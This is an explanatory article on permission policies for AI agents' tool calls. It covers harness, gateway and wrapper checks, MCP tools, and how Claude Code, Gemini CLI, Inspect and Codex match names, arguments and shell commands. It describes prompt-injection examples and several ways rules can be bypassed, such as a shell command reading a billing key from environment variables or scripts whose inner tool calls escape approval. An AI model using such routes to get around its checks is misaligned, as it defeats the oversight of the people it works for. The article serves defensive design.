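# Tool-use policies for AI agents: matching tools to permitted actions, and handling tools that no rule covers

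## Agents, tools and the check before each call

A tool-use policy is a set of rules for deciding whether each action an AI agent proposes goes ahead. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. A tool is a named function with defined arguments, and its effect can be as small as reading a file or as large as running any command on a computer. Each time the model proposes a call, the software around it checks the policy and then allows the call, denies it, or asks, which means holding the call until someone approves it.

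Operating systems have controlled which programs may open which files for half a century, and much of the vocabulary of tool-use policies comes from them. Unlike an ordinary program, which requests what its author wrote, an agent makes requests that depend on whatever text its model has read, including text by strangers. Some of its tools may also belong to outside suppliers, who can add new ones at any time. A tool-use policy therefore has to define how a rule identifies the calls it is meant to cover and what happens to a call that no rule covers.

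### From proposal to result

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between model and application as a contract. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema of its arguments. The model returns plain text or a structured request containing a tool's name and argument values. The request has no effect outside the conversation until the application reads it and runs the function. The application then puts the output into its next message to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more tool requests. The model receives only the schema and the result, never the function's code. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent.

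Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for agents, lists building prompts, calling the model and handling tools, including approvals, among a harness's usual jobs. (Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* instead uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model works under.) The harness holds every tool request before anything runs, so it can check each one at that point.

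Take an office agent that answers billing queries for a small company. It has five tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| files_read | path | returns the contents of a file |
| billing_get_invoice | invoice number | returns one invoice |
| billing_refund | invoice number, amount | pays money back to a customer |
| mail_send | recipient, subject, body | sends an email |
| shell | command | runs any command on the agent's machine |

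Three of these belong to the harness. The two billing tools come from a server run by another company and are provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside servers offer tools to agents. The harness requests a list of tools from the server and receives their names, descriptions and argument schemas. To call a tool, it sends back the tool's name and arguments. According to the protocol's architecture overview, the host, which is the application in which the agent runs, is responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. MCP is widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the release post for its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

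The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol explicitly allows a server's list of tools to change. Some weeks after the office agent goes into service, the billing company adds a tool named billing_export_all, which copies every customer's invoices into a single file. Nobody at the small company has written a rule for this tool.

### The policy as a function

A compact definition comes from Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of a harness whose code is public. They write the permission decision as a function:

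D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ (sigma) the current state of the run, and P the policy in force. PROMPT means "ask". The function returns exactly one decision for each combination of tool, arguments, state and policy.

The policy consists mostly of rules, each with four parts: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the state, and an outcome. A rule matches a call only when all three conditions hold. The small company might write a rule that allows a call to billing_refund if the amount is at most $50 and the agent has made no other refund in the session. A proposed refund of $80 fails the argument condition, so the rule does not apply and another part of the policy must determine the outcome.

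In Agentao, the harness processes each batch of proposed calls in a fixed order. It first sends malformed calls back to the model with an error message, then makes and records a decision on each remaining call. A denied call never runs, and the model is told of the refusal and instructed not to try the same thing by other means. If the decision is "ask", the harness puts the call to the user or the host application and cancels it if the answer is no. The harness runs the surviving calls only after these steps, then adds their cleaned-up results to the conversation. Jin and colleagues also separate listing a tool from authorising its use. A host can hide tools to narrow what the model attempts, but every call to a visible tool still has to pass the check. Their paper describes a design and reports no measurements, so it provides no evidence of how well such a check works.

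State is the easiest input to overlook. The system in *Agenra* (2026) checks each call against the state of the task and deducts from a quota, or uses up an approval, before the tool runs. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models the check as a monitor that returns an answer and a new state with each decision, so one event can change the answers to later calls. In Dongol's simplest version, the state is the set of tools the agent currently holds, and reading untrusted content removes some of them. For the office agent, opening a supplier's document with files_read could switch off mail_send for the rest of the session. The drawback, as Dongol points out, is that a task that requires a reply after the reading can no longer finish.

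Arguments also need care, because the model writes them. *Agentao* includes an example of a support desk where the harness automatically sends a reply to a customer if the call carries a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so anyone who can steer it into sending a bad reply can presumably also steer it into reporting 0.95. A limit on the refund amount does not have this weakness, because the billing system pays out the same amount that the rule checked.

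### Why the check stands outside the model

The company could instead tell the agent in its instructions never to refund more than $50 without asking. This is worth doing, and a good model will usually comply, but unlike the rule, the instruction doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic makes this distinction in the permissions documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, where instructions in a prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the program allows.

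Models sometimes misread instructions, which is one reason to want more than a prompt. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox reads an email that tells it to forward the last ten messages to the attacker's address. The model's prompt contains both the user's task and the email, and a vulnerable model may follow the email's instructions. Developers train models to recognise such text and monitor live traffic for it, but Anthropic acknowledges that even its combined safeguards are no guarantee. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences against injections and jailbreaks.

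A hidden instruction in a supplier's document can therefore change what the office agent proposes, but it cannot affect the code that compares the amount with 50, provided that the agent cannot edit the policy file. Jin and colleagues likewise assume in their threat model that the language model is an unreliable component that an attacker may manipulate, and that natural-language instructions are not a dependable security boundary.

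Some test results support putting a check between the model and its tools. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a layer there that compares sensitive arguments, such as a recipient or a file, with what the user asked for. Across 110 attacks on one live model, the model proposed 17 corrupted calls and the layer blocked them all. That is a small number, and at least 93 of the attacks never produced a bad call to block. Moving a rule out of the prompt and into a check makes it binding, but the rule must also be well chosen, as a separate and more instructive set of 50 attacks shows. In these, the harmful argument came from a trusted source, but the user had not authorised its use. A check that looked only at where arguments came from, also outside the model, let all 50 through. The check against the user's intent stopped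 all 50. A stricter check modelled on an earlier defence called CaMeL also stopped them all, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

### Complete mediation, and three places for the check

All of this presupposes that no call goes around the check. The name for that requirement is complete mediation, and it dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of their eight design principles: the system must check every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. (Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, holds that access should require a positive grant.)

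Dongol restates the requirement for agents, saying that the model must reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. The monitor takes one request at a time, so a harness that runs calls in parallel must still submit them for checking one by one. The proofs concern agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, but the condition makes sense for any agent. A harness meets it by executing every call and fetch itself and checking each one first, which rules out giving the agent a browser that the monitor does not control.

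A less obvious gap occurs when the model's provider runs a tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search, web fetching and code execution, among others. The tool has usually finished by the time the application sees the call. The harness can decide whether to offer the tool, but it generally cannot check each call before it runs.

Developers can put the check in three places. Claude Code and Agentao put it inside the harness, where it can use the conversation, the user's settings and local tools such as the shell.

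The second place for the check is a gateway, a program through which agents send their requests to tool servers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway from Amazon's cloud division that checks each request against the rules before granting access to the tool. The rules are stored outside the agent's code, so a company can apply the same rules to agents built by different teams. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a research version that runs as a separate process and is the only path between the agent and an MCP server, which also keeps the rules out of the agent's reach. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, the tool's name has been included in a header of the web request, so a gateway can authorise a call by tool name without unpacking the message.

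However, a gateway usually checks a call without access to the user's request, because under MCP's design the full conversation stays with the host. It also governs only the traffic that passes through it. For the office agent, that would include calls to the two billing tools but not to files_read or shell, which run on the agent's own machine.

Finally, a developer can wrap the check around a single tool or build it into the server that provides the tool. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls. A wrapper around billing_refund could look up the invoice and refuse to refund more than the customer paid, which a harness or gateway would seldom know. The wrapper works whichever agent makes the call, but it protects only that tool, so a new tool such as billing_export_all has no wrapper when it is added.

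### Sandboxes and credentials

A tool-use policy checks what a call declares before the tool starts, whereas a sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a container places on the tool while it runs. *Kairos* (2026) notes that all monitors at the level of tool calls have access only to the actions that an agent declares. With a tool like shell, the declared action may not show what the call will do. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule against reading a certain file covers the file tools and familiar commands such as cat, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. A sandbox that blocks access to the file also stops the script from reading it, and Anthropic recommends using both the rule and the sandbox.

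Conversely, a sandbox can miss what a rule on tool calls would catch. A sandbox around the office agent could permit or block connections to the billing server, but a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund use the same connection, so only a rule that checks the amount can distinguish them. Some newer systems fall between these two approaches. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one that intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and blocks the dangerous ones while the rest of the tool's work continues.

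Credentials are the keys and tokens that a tool presents to an outside system. They limit what that system will accept, whatever the policy permits. If the office agent's billing tools hold a read-only key, refunds will fail even if a rule allows them. If they hold an administrator's key, only the policy limits which refunds the model can make, and the shell tool may offer a way around it. A shell command that finds the key in the machine's environment variables and contacts the billing system directly bypasses the rule on billing_refund. Claude Code guards against a small part of this risk. It normally runs ps, a command that lists running programs, without asking, but it asks for approval when the options could make ps print environment variables.

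An MCP server can also filter its tool list by the caller's credentials. billing_export_all might never appear in the office agent's list if the agent's token is limited to single invoices and refunds, but with a broad token, the new tool appears the next time the harness requests the list.

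## How a rule recognises a tool call: names, patterns and arguments

The billing company adds billing_export_all after the small company has written its rules, so whether any rule covers the new tool depends on how broadly the existing rules match. A rule that names billing_refund covers only that tool. A rule for every name beginning with billing_ covers the export tool as soon as it appears. That is useful if the rule's outcome is "ask", but risky if it is "allow", because the agent can then call a tool that nobody at the small company has reviewed.

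Frameworks offer half a dozen ways to match a call. The table applies each to the office agent, assuming the billing tools come from an MCP server registered as "billing". A glob is a pattern in which * stands for any run of characters. A regular expression is a pattern written in a richer language, with alternatives, repetition and sets of characters.

| Condition | Example | Calls it matches |
|---|---|---|
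| Exact name | billing_refund | that tool only |
| Prefix | billing_ | every tool whose name starts this way, including billing_export_all |
| Glob | *_send | mail_send, and any later tool with the same ending |
| Regular expression | ^billing_[gr] | billing_get_invoice and billing_refund, but not billing_export_all |
| Server | server is "billing" | every tool the server offers, whatever its name |
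| Argument value | billing_refund, amount 50 | refunds of exactly $50 |

### Names, prefixes and servers

An exact name is the most predictable way to match a tool, provided the rule's author knows which name the harness uses. Claude Code displays one tool as "Stop Task", but its canonical name is TaskStop. According to Anthropic, only the canonical name works in a permission rule, so a deny rule for Stop Task blocks nothing. Claude Code catches this mistake by printing a warning at startup when a deny or ask rule doesn't match the name of any known tool. But it skips the check for names containing an underscore, and the full names of MCP tools always contain several. If the small company misspells billing_export_all in a deny rule, it gets no warning.

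Inspect, a framework for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a different surprise. In its policies a name without wildcard characters is a prefix, so a rule for bash also matches bash_session, as UK AISI's *Tool Approval* points out. A policy for the office agent could look like this:

```yaml
approvers:
  - name: human
    tools: ["billing_refund", "mail_send", "shell"]
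  - name: auto
    tools: ["files_read", "billing_get_invoice"]
```

The first entry sends refunds, emails and shell commands to a person, and the second approves file reading and invoice lookups automatically. Neither covers billing_export_all. But if the supplier adds a tool called billing_get_invoices_all, the second entry will approve it because its name starts with billing_get_invoice, which few readers of the policy would expect. Prefix matching is harmless in the first entry, where it only sends a few more tools to a person. A pattern with wildcard characters must match the whole name, so a policy author who wants to match only billing_get_invoice can write billing_get_invoic[e], where the brackets hold a set of one letter.

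The name in the call may also differ from the name of the tool that runs. Inspect can host an outside agent that has its own loop and declares its own tool names. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on 31 October 2026, that makes approval policies match such a call by the tool it will run, whatever name the agent declared. In earlier versions, a correctly spelled rule could presumably miss its tool.

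With MCP, two servers can offer tools that share a name, so harnesses add the server's name to the tool's. In Claude Code the refund tool becomes mcp__billing__billing_refund. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, uses single underscores and makes it mcp_billing_billing_refund. An author can write patterns over these long names, but Google's *Policy engine* recommends putting the server in a field of its own. The body of a working rule then reads:

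```toml
mcpName = "billing"
toolName = "billing_get_invoice"
decision = "allow"
priority = 200
```

This rule matches only the billing_get_invoice tool on the billing server. It doesn't match billing_export_all, or a tool called billing_get_invoice on another server. If the rule's author leaves out toolName, the rule covers every tool the billing server offers.

Gemini CLI extracts the server's name from the long name by splitting at the first underscore after "mcp_". If the company had registered the server as billing_eu, the refund tool's long name would be mcp_billing_eu_billing_refund, which would be parsed as server "billing" and tool "eu_billing_refund". Google warns that wildcard rules and security policies can then fail silently, and advises against underscores in server names. When a deny rule fails this way, whatever other rule or default applies will govern the call. If the company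 also has a server named billing, that server's rules might apply instead.

Claude Code has much the same ambiguity with names that contain a double underscore, but an ambiguous name covers fewer tools in an allow rule than in a deny or ask rule. If one server is named reports and another is named reports__v2, an allow rule for mcp__reports__v2 does not match the second server's tools, because Claude Code treats it as a rule about the first server. A deny or ask rule with the same text does match the second server's tools.

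### Why an allow rule accepts fewer wildcards

Claude Code likewise restricts wildcards in tool names more tightly in allow rules than in deny or ask rules. A deny or ask rule can use `*` to match every tool, or `mcp__*` to match every tool from every MCP server. An allow rule can use a wildcard only after the literal name of one server, as in `mcp__billing__billing_get_*`. Claude Code skips allow rules for `*`, `B*` or `mcp__*`.

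An overly broad pattern is harder to notice in an allow rule than in a deny rule. If a deny rule blocks a tool that somebody needs, the task fails, and the rule's author finds out and narrows it. An overly broad allow rule lets extra calls run without causing a failure, so the author may never learn of them. It can also approve tools that don't exist yet. For example, an allow rule for `mcp__*` would approve every tool on a server that someone connects next month, before anybody had looked at the list of tools.

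Naming the server limits this to servers the user chose to configure, but the office agent could still gain access to new tools on those servers. The rule `mcp__billing__*` is valid as an allow rule and would approve `billing_export_all` as soon as the server added it. The narrower `mcp__billing__billing_get_*` would not, but it relies on the supplier, who picks the names, to use "get" only for harmless tools. For a server whose list can change, naming each allowed tool in full takes a few extra lines and is the only one of these forms that doesn't approve tools with new names.

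Some frameworks don't make this distinction. Gemini CLI accepts `*` and `mcp_*` with any decision, and the first sample policy in Inspect's manual ends with an entry that approves every call the earlier entries didn't match. This seems defensible for Inspect, which is used to test models, often in a container set up for the purpose, where a stray call does little harm. It seems less defensible for an agent connected to a company's billing system, where a stray call could do more.

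Claude Code applies the same asymmetry to file paths. An allow rule for editing src/** covers only the src directory directly under the working directory, while a deny rule for reading secrets/** covers any directory of that name at any depth below the working directory. If a path runs through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, an allow rule applies only when both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies when either matches. In Cowork, a mode of Anthropic's desktop app where the shell tool has a different name, a deny rule for the whole Bash tool also blocks the Cowork version, but an allow rule for Bash does not allow it.

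The same pattern can match more calls in the deny list than in the allow list, so moving a rule from one list to the other can change which calls it matches as well as whether they are permitted.

### Matching on arguments

A rule that matches only tool names cannot enforce the small company's limit on refunds. It must also check the refund amount, and frameworks vary in how well they support this.

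In Inspect, an entry can list arguments with a glob for each one's value. Every listed argument must be present, its whole value must match, and numbers are matched as text. Automatically approving whole-dollar refunds of up to $50 therefore takes three entries, with the globs "[0-9]", "[1-4][0-9]" and "50", and a last entry that sends all other refunds to a person. This is clumsy, but it fails safely. UK AISI notes that 10 and 10.0 count as different values, so a refund of 40.0 would match none of the three globs and would wait for a person.

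Gemini CLI converts all the arguments into a single string of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and tests a regular expression against it. Unlike Inspect's globs, the expression need not match to the end of the value. An allow rule with the pattern `"amount":[1-4]?[0-9]`, which appears to limit refunds to $49, therefore also matches refunds of $80 and $4000, because the 8 or the 40 is enough for a match. The pattern has to specify where the number ends, as in `"amount":([1-4]?[0-9]|50)[,}]`, which requires a comma or a closing brace after the last digit. For shell commands, Google advises against using `^`, the usual sign for "start of text", because it matches the start of the JSON string and not the start of the command.

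Claude Code doesn't let an allow rule match on a named parameter. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is because one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. This is reasonable, since a $30 refund may still be on the wrong invoice. Inspect leaves that judgement to the rule's author, since a call that matches on the listed arguments may also carry any others.

Deny and ask rules in Claude Code can match parameters. For instance, Agent(model:opus) as a deny rule stops the agent from starting a helper agent on Anthropic's Opus model. Claude Code compares the value exactly as the model sent it, so this rule matches the short name "opus" but not the full model identifier. A rule never matches a parameter that the call leaves out, so Agent(model:*) doesn't match a call that relies on the default model. Rules also can't match fields nested inside an object.

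A parameter rule for an MCP server's tools works only as a deny rule given on the command line. Claude Code skips any MCP rule in a settings file that contains parentheses, and lists the rule among the invalid settings when an interactive session starts. The company therefore cannot set its $50 limit as a rule in Claude Code's settings. It would have to write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each call and that can return a decision.

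Code also suits the other half of the company's rule, that the agent has made no earlier refund in the session, because a pattern over a name and its arguments is checked against one call at a time. A custom approver in Inspect is a Python function that receives the conversation so far along with the call, so it can count the refunds.

Any condition on an argument must check the same value the tool uses. A limit on the amount would do little if the approver and the billing system could read the same field as two different numbers. Inspect now checks a call's arguments against the tool's schema and converts them to the declared types before any approver receives them, then runs the tool on values rebuilt from the approved ones. UK AISI lists a fix from 28 October 2026 for cases where approvers received arguments that were unvalidated or converted differently.

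Some tools put the choice of action in an argument, so a rule has to check that argument as well as the tool's name to tell one action from another. Inspect's computer tool operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, and its "action" argument specifies which kind of step to take. The example policy in Inspect's manual sends a call to a person if the action is "key" (a key combination) or matches "*_click", and approves the rest.

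A rule can control a tool that clicks on a screen only up to a point. The policy can hold every click for approval, but a click's coordinates don't show whether the button is marked "Cancel" or "Pay". If the office agent used the billing company's website through such a tool, a person would have to approve every click or accept that some unapproved clicks might issue refunds. The two billing tools give a rule much more to check, because their calls include a named invoice and an amount.

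Gemini CLI has a tool of this kind, invoke_agent, which starts helper agents, and Google solved the problem in the policy engine. When the main agent calls invoke_agent, the engine treats the requested helper's name as a tool name, so a policy author can allow one helper and deny another with ordinary rules. This works because there are few helpers and each has a fixed name.

### Shell commands

A shell has no such list. Its one argument can hold a single harmless command or a page of code, so a rule has to match the text of that argument, and rule syntax is most elaborate for shells.

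Claude Code's shell tool is called Bash, and a typical allow rule for it is Bash(git log *). Git is a program for tracking versions of files, and "git log" lists past changes. The rule matches "git log" by itself or followed by anything. It doesn't match "git push", which sends changes to a server, or a log command with an option between "git" and "log". In the second case, the user sees at most an unneeded prompt.

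Small changes to such a rule can change which commands it allows. Claude Code matches everything before the first `*` as written, so that text limits what the rule covers. `Bash(git *)` allows every git command. `Bash(git * main)` requires the command to end in `main`, but the `*` can stand for any subcommand and any options before it, including one that makes git run another program. Claude Code warns about such rules at startup. With a space before the `*`, `Bash(ls *)` covers the command `ls`, which lists files. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program.

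A wildcard after a program that runs code allows almost anything. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for such grants in the agent configuration files of 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of the 2,660 that held an assembled agent setup, 67 (2.5%) granted unrestricted use of the shell or broad use of a program that can run code. For example, Bash(python:*) lets the agent run any Python program. Including reusable sets of instructions that bring their own tool approvals raised the total to 165 setups (6.2%). The repositories advertise or distribute agent tooling, so the rate elsewhere could well differ. Kapner and colleagues counted what the files declare and did not observe whether agents used these grants.

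The study also showed how hard these rules are to read correctly. Its scanner had flagged wildcard rules for find, a program that searches for files, because find has an option that runs other commands. A separately written audit script flagged them too. Both were wrong about Claude Code, which does not let a wildcard rule approve that option or the one that deletes files. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. The mistake arose because the effect of a wildcard rule depended on how Claude Code treats find in particular. An administrator reviewing a colleague's settings file by eye is unlikely to judge such rules more accurately.

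Codex avoids some problems of text matching by comparing lists of words. Its rules name the first words of a command, and each word in the rule must equal the word in the same position. Here is a working rule, shortened from an example in OpenAI's *Rules*, for gh, GitHub's command-line program:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

A Codex rule for "gh pr view" matches "gh pr view 7888" with any further options. It misses the similar command "gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888" because the third word is "--repo" instead of "view". The rule's author can allow alternatives at a position, such as "view" or "list", but cannot skip a word. The rule can also include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. Because Codex compares whole words, a rule for "ls" does not match "lsof".

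A Codex rule controls whether a command may run outside the sandbox. An "allow" rule lets the command run there without a prompt, so an overly broad one removes the protection of both the sandbox and the prompt.

Models often put several commands into one call, and a rule that looked only at the first words would approve whatever came after them. Suppose that the rules allow "git add" and say "prompt" for rm, the command that deletes files, and that the model proposes `git add . && rm -rf build`. The && runs the second command if the first succeeds. Codex handles the call as follows:

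1. It receives a list of three items: the shell's name, an option meaning "run this script", and the script itself as one string. It recognises this form and does not yet compare the list with the rules.
2. It checks whether the script is simple. A simple script contains only plain words, joined by the operators for "and then", "or else", "next" and "send the output to". Variables, wildcards, redirection to files, loops and the like disqualify it.
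3. This script is simple, so Codex parses it and splits it into two commands, "git add ." and "rm -rf build".
4. It compares each command with the rules. The first gets "allow" and the second gets "prompt".
5. It applies the strictest result to the whole call, so the user gets a prompt before anything runs.

If no rule mentioned rm, the "git add" rule still would not allow the call to run automatically, because the second command would need its own approval.

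When a script fails the test in the second step, Codex leaves it whole and compares the rules with the original list, which begins with the name of the shell. The allow rule for "git add" therefore doesn't match a complicated script that contains that command. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules but not for restrictive ones. By the same description, a rule that forbids rm does not match a complicated script containing rm, because the list starts with "bash". Such a script still has no approval to leave the sandbox, so the user keeps some protection, but the rule against rm no longer applies. A rule author could also undo the protection by allowing the shell itself, since a rule that allows "bash -lc" would match every script that Codex does not split.

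Joshi (2026) argues in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that no single reading of a command is suitable for both approving and refusing it. Approval requires an exact reading that leaves no doubt about what the shell will do, while refusal requires a broad one that catches anything that might be dangerous. Joshi therefore suggests using a strict reading for allow rules and a permissive one for deny rules, although this leads to more approval requests for odd but harmless commands.

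Claude Code comes close to this. An allow rule lets a compound command through only if every part is approved, while a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, including parts nested inside other commands or loops. A command may also begin by setting a variable for the program that follows. Claude Code ignores any such variable when matching deny and ask rules, but when matching allow rules it ignores only those on a short list of safe variables. If it cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only, and it also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters.

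*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. It describes how Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, undoes common ways of disguising a command before comparing it with 47 patterns for dangerous commands. Gemini CLI asks the user about any command that redirects input or output, unless a matching allow rule explicitly permits redirection.

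The strict reading is still hard to get right. Joshi argues that a command may run without approval only if the harness reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. He tested his own harness, Crewroom, against that standard, and it failed. A ready-made parser for shell grammar helps, but Joshi notes that it brings its own bugs. Listing the few safe forms of shell language is safer than listing the unsafe features, because the harness then sends everything unfamiliar to the user instead of letting through any unsafe feature missing from the list. Codex's test for a simple script uses a list of safe forms.

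Users create many of their command rules by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. The saved rule can vary in width. A rule for the exact command is safest but leads to repeated prompts, while a rule for the whole tool covers anything the shell can do. Most designs save something in between. OpenCode, another open-source agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, parses the command and looks up how many leading words to keep for that program in a dictionary of about 130 entries. It keeps two for git and three for "npm run", so approving one commit saves a rule for "git commit" followed by anything. A language model generated the dictionary, and if an entry were one word too short, the same click would approve the whole program instead of a single subcommand.

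Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part of a compound command that needed approval, up to five. It offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Joshi recommends the same kind of display, and would limit permission to leave the sandbox to a byte-for-byte identical command. That limit seems right for commands with serious effects, even though changing a single space would trigger the prompt again.

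A rule that matches the text of a command covers only the ways of writing it that the rule's author and the harness's developers anticipated, however well the harness parses commands. Operating systems provide many ways to run the same program, and a model that fails with one may try another without ill intent. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule is still useful for catching ordinary mistakes and for making the agent pause before a push or a deletion.

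Rules are more dependable when the tool's argument has a fixed structure. Anthropic warns that shell patterns meant to restrict a program's arguments are fragile, giving web access as an example. It recommends blocking the usual download commands and allowing Claude Code's web-fetching tool for chosen domains. That tool takes an address, so the harness can extract the hostname and compare it with the rule piece by piece. In the domain pattern example.*, the wildcard stops at a dot, so the pattern matches example.org but not example.evil.com, which an attacker could register. The restriction applies only to that tool, so an agent can bypass it if its shell can still reach the network.

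Codex's code mode extends the problem of the single argument, because the model writes a script that calls the other tools. When Inspect hosts Codex in this mode, the only call the model proposes is "exec", which runs the script. UK AISI warns that approval policies review that call but not the calls the script makes to tools on the host machine. Inspect refuses those inner calls unless the evaluator turns off the requirement that the model must first have proposed each one. Even a careful rule for billing_refund would then not apply, because the script would make the refund and the policy would have checked only the call to exec.

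## Sorting tools into action categories

Rules that name each tool suit the office agent, which has only five tools. A company whose agents have 200 tools would need 200 decisions, and each would require someone to work out what the tool does and whether an agent may do that without asking. The company can settle these two questions separately by using action categories, which are classes of effect such as reading or deleting. One table, c, assigns each tool to a category, and another, d, gives each category a decision. The outcome for a call is d(c(tool)).

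With four categories (say read, write, delete and execute), the administrator makes four decisions, and a company that starts to require approval for deletions changes one entry. The table of tools still has 200 entries, and each must be correct. If someone files a deletion tool under "read", it gets the decision meant for reading, and an administrator reviewing the four decisions won't notice the error. Categories mainly change who can do the work. One careful person can classify tools for many companies, because whether a tool deletes tickets is close to a matter of fact. Each company has its own view, however, on whether agents should delete tickets unasked.

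*Atomix* (2026) describes a research system that holds back an agent's outside effects until it is clear whether the task will go ahead. The system relies on developers to label what each tool does. In experiments, no irreversible effect escaped in 200 trials with correct labels, but 17 escaped with a wrong effect class. Developers got an alert if they forgot to supply an undo routine, but not if they chose the wrong class.

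### How three products draw the lines

*Agent tool governance*, from the software development platform GitLab, describes a beta feature that sorts tools into three classes. Read tools only retrieve or display information, and they default to "Always Allow". Write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools remove them. Both default to "Always Ask", in which the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the call. Another mode, "Always Deny", hides a tool from the agent, but no class has it by default.

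GitLab's write and delete tools have the same default, so until an administrator changes a setting, it only matters whether a tool is classed as read. On the settings page, administrators set each tool separately, so denying all deletions requires finding every delete tool and changing it. The classes therefore provide sensible starting values but save little work after that.

In GitLab's scheme, the office agent's files_read and billing_get_invoice would be read tools, and billing_refund and mail_send would be write tools. The shell doesn't fit any single category because it can perform all three kinds of action. billing_export_all, which was added later, is arguably a read tool too, so it would run without a prompt even though it gives the agent every customer's records at once.

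APort makes a permission plugin for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. The plugin maps tool names to policy packs, each a bundle of checks for one kind of action. The limits that a pack applies come from the agent's "passport", a file the owner fills in. The map in APort's *OpenClaw tools, policies, and passport* looks like this:

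| OpenClaw tool | Policy pack | Limits in the passport |
|---|---|---|
| exec | system.command.execute.v1 | allowed commands, blocked patterns |
| message, messaging.* | messaging.message.send.v1 | messages per minute and per day |
| read | data.file.read.v1 | allowed paths, blocked patterns such as key files |
| write | data.file.write.v1 | allowed paths, blocked system directories |
| git.* | code.repository.merge.v1 | limits on merging code |
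| mcp.* | mcp.tool.execute.v1 | limits for MCP |
| edit, browser and others | none | none |

Here, a category sets conditions on a tool's arguments instead of a flat "allow" or "ask". This suits tools whose danger depends on how much they do or where they do it. For example, an agent limited to 20 messages a day can still do its job, but an injected instruction to write to 5,000 customers would fail.

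The map is uneven, however. The `write` tool has path limits, but `edit` and `apply_patch`, which also change files, have no pack, and the harness lets them through under the plugin's usual setting. All MCP tools share one pack, so `billing_get_invoice` and `billing_refund` fall in the same category. APort's documentation lists `read` and `write` as unmapped near the top but as "now protected" further down. The first passage is presumably outdated, but an administrator would have to test the plugin to know whether the limit on key files applies.

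OpenClaw groups its tools mostly by subject area. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*, group:fs holds read, write, edit and apply_patch, group:web holds two search tools and a page fetcher, and group:runtime holds the tools that run commands and code. There is also a group for messaging and about ten others. OpenClaw offers profiles for common jobs as well. The "coding" profile, for example, includes the file, web and runtime groups.

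Subject groups sort tools by what an agent is for, which makes them convenient for setting up a new agent but a poor fit for rules about effects. To stop an agent changing files, an administrator can either deny group:fs, which also blocks reading, or list the three tools that make changes. The coding and messaging profiles also include every MCP server the user has configured, whatever its tools do.

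OpenClaw's developers decide which tools each group contains, so they can change a user's policy without touching the user's settings. When they added a new setup-and-repair helper to two existing groups, every rule that allowed or denied those groups began to cover the helper. They left the transcripts tool out of the media group so that existing rules would keep their meaning. Adding a tool to a group can give it permissions that nobody considered for it, but a tool left out may not be covered by a ban that the user would probably have wanted to extend to it.

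### Labels from the tool's author

In these three products the vendor fills in most of the table, on the administrator's behalf. No vendor can do that for an MCP server it has never seen, so the protocol lets the server's author attach labels to each tool, called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post on the project's blog, lists a display title and four true-or-false fields:

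| Field | Default | Meaning when true | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | false | the tool does not modify its environment | skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | true | its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | false | repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | true | the tool deals with outside entities | check the output for untrusted content |

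All the annotations are optional. By default, a client has to assume that a tool without them makes changes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the July 2026 revision of the specification, also counts a tool without annotations as destructive.

The specification doesn't guarantee that annotations are accurate, and it requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for developers, has a stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The reviewers settled on calling every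 field a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

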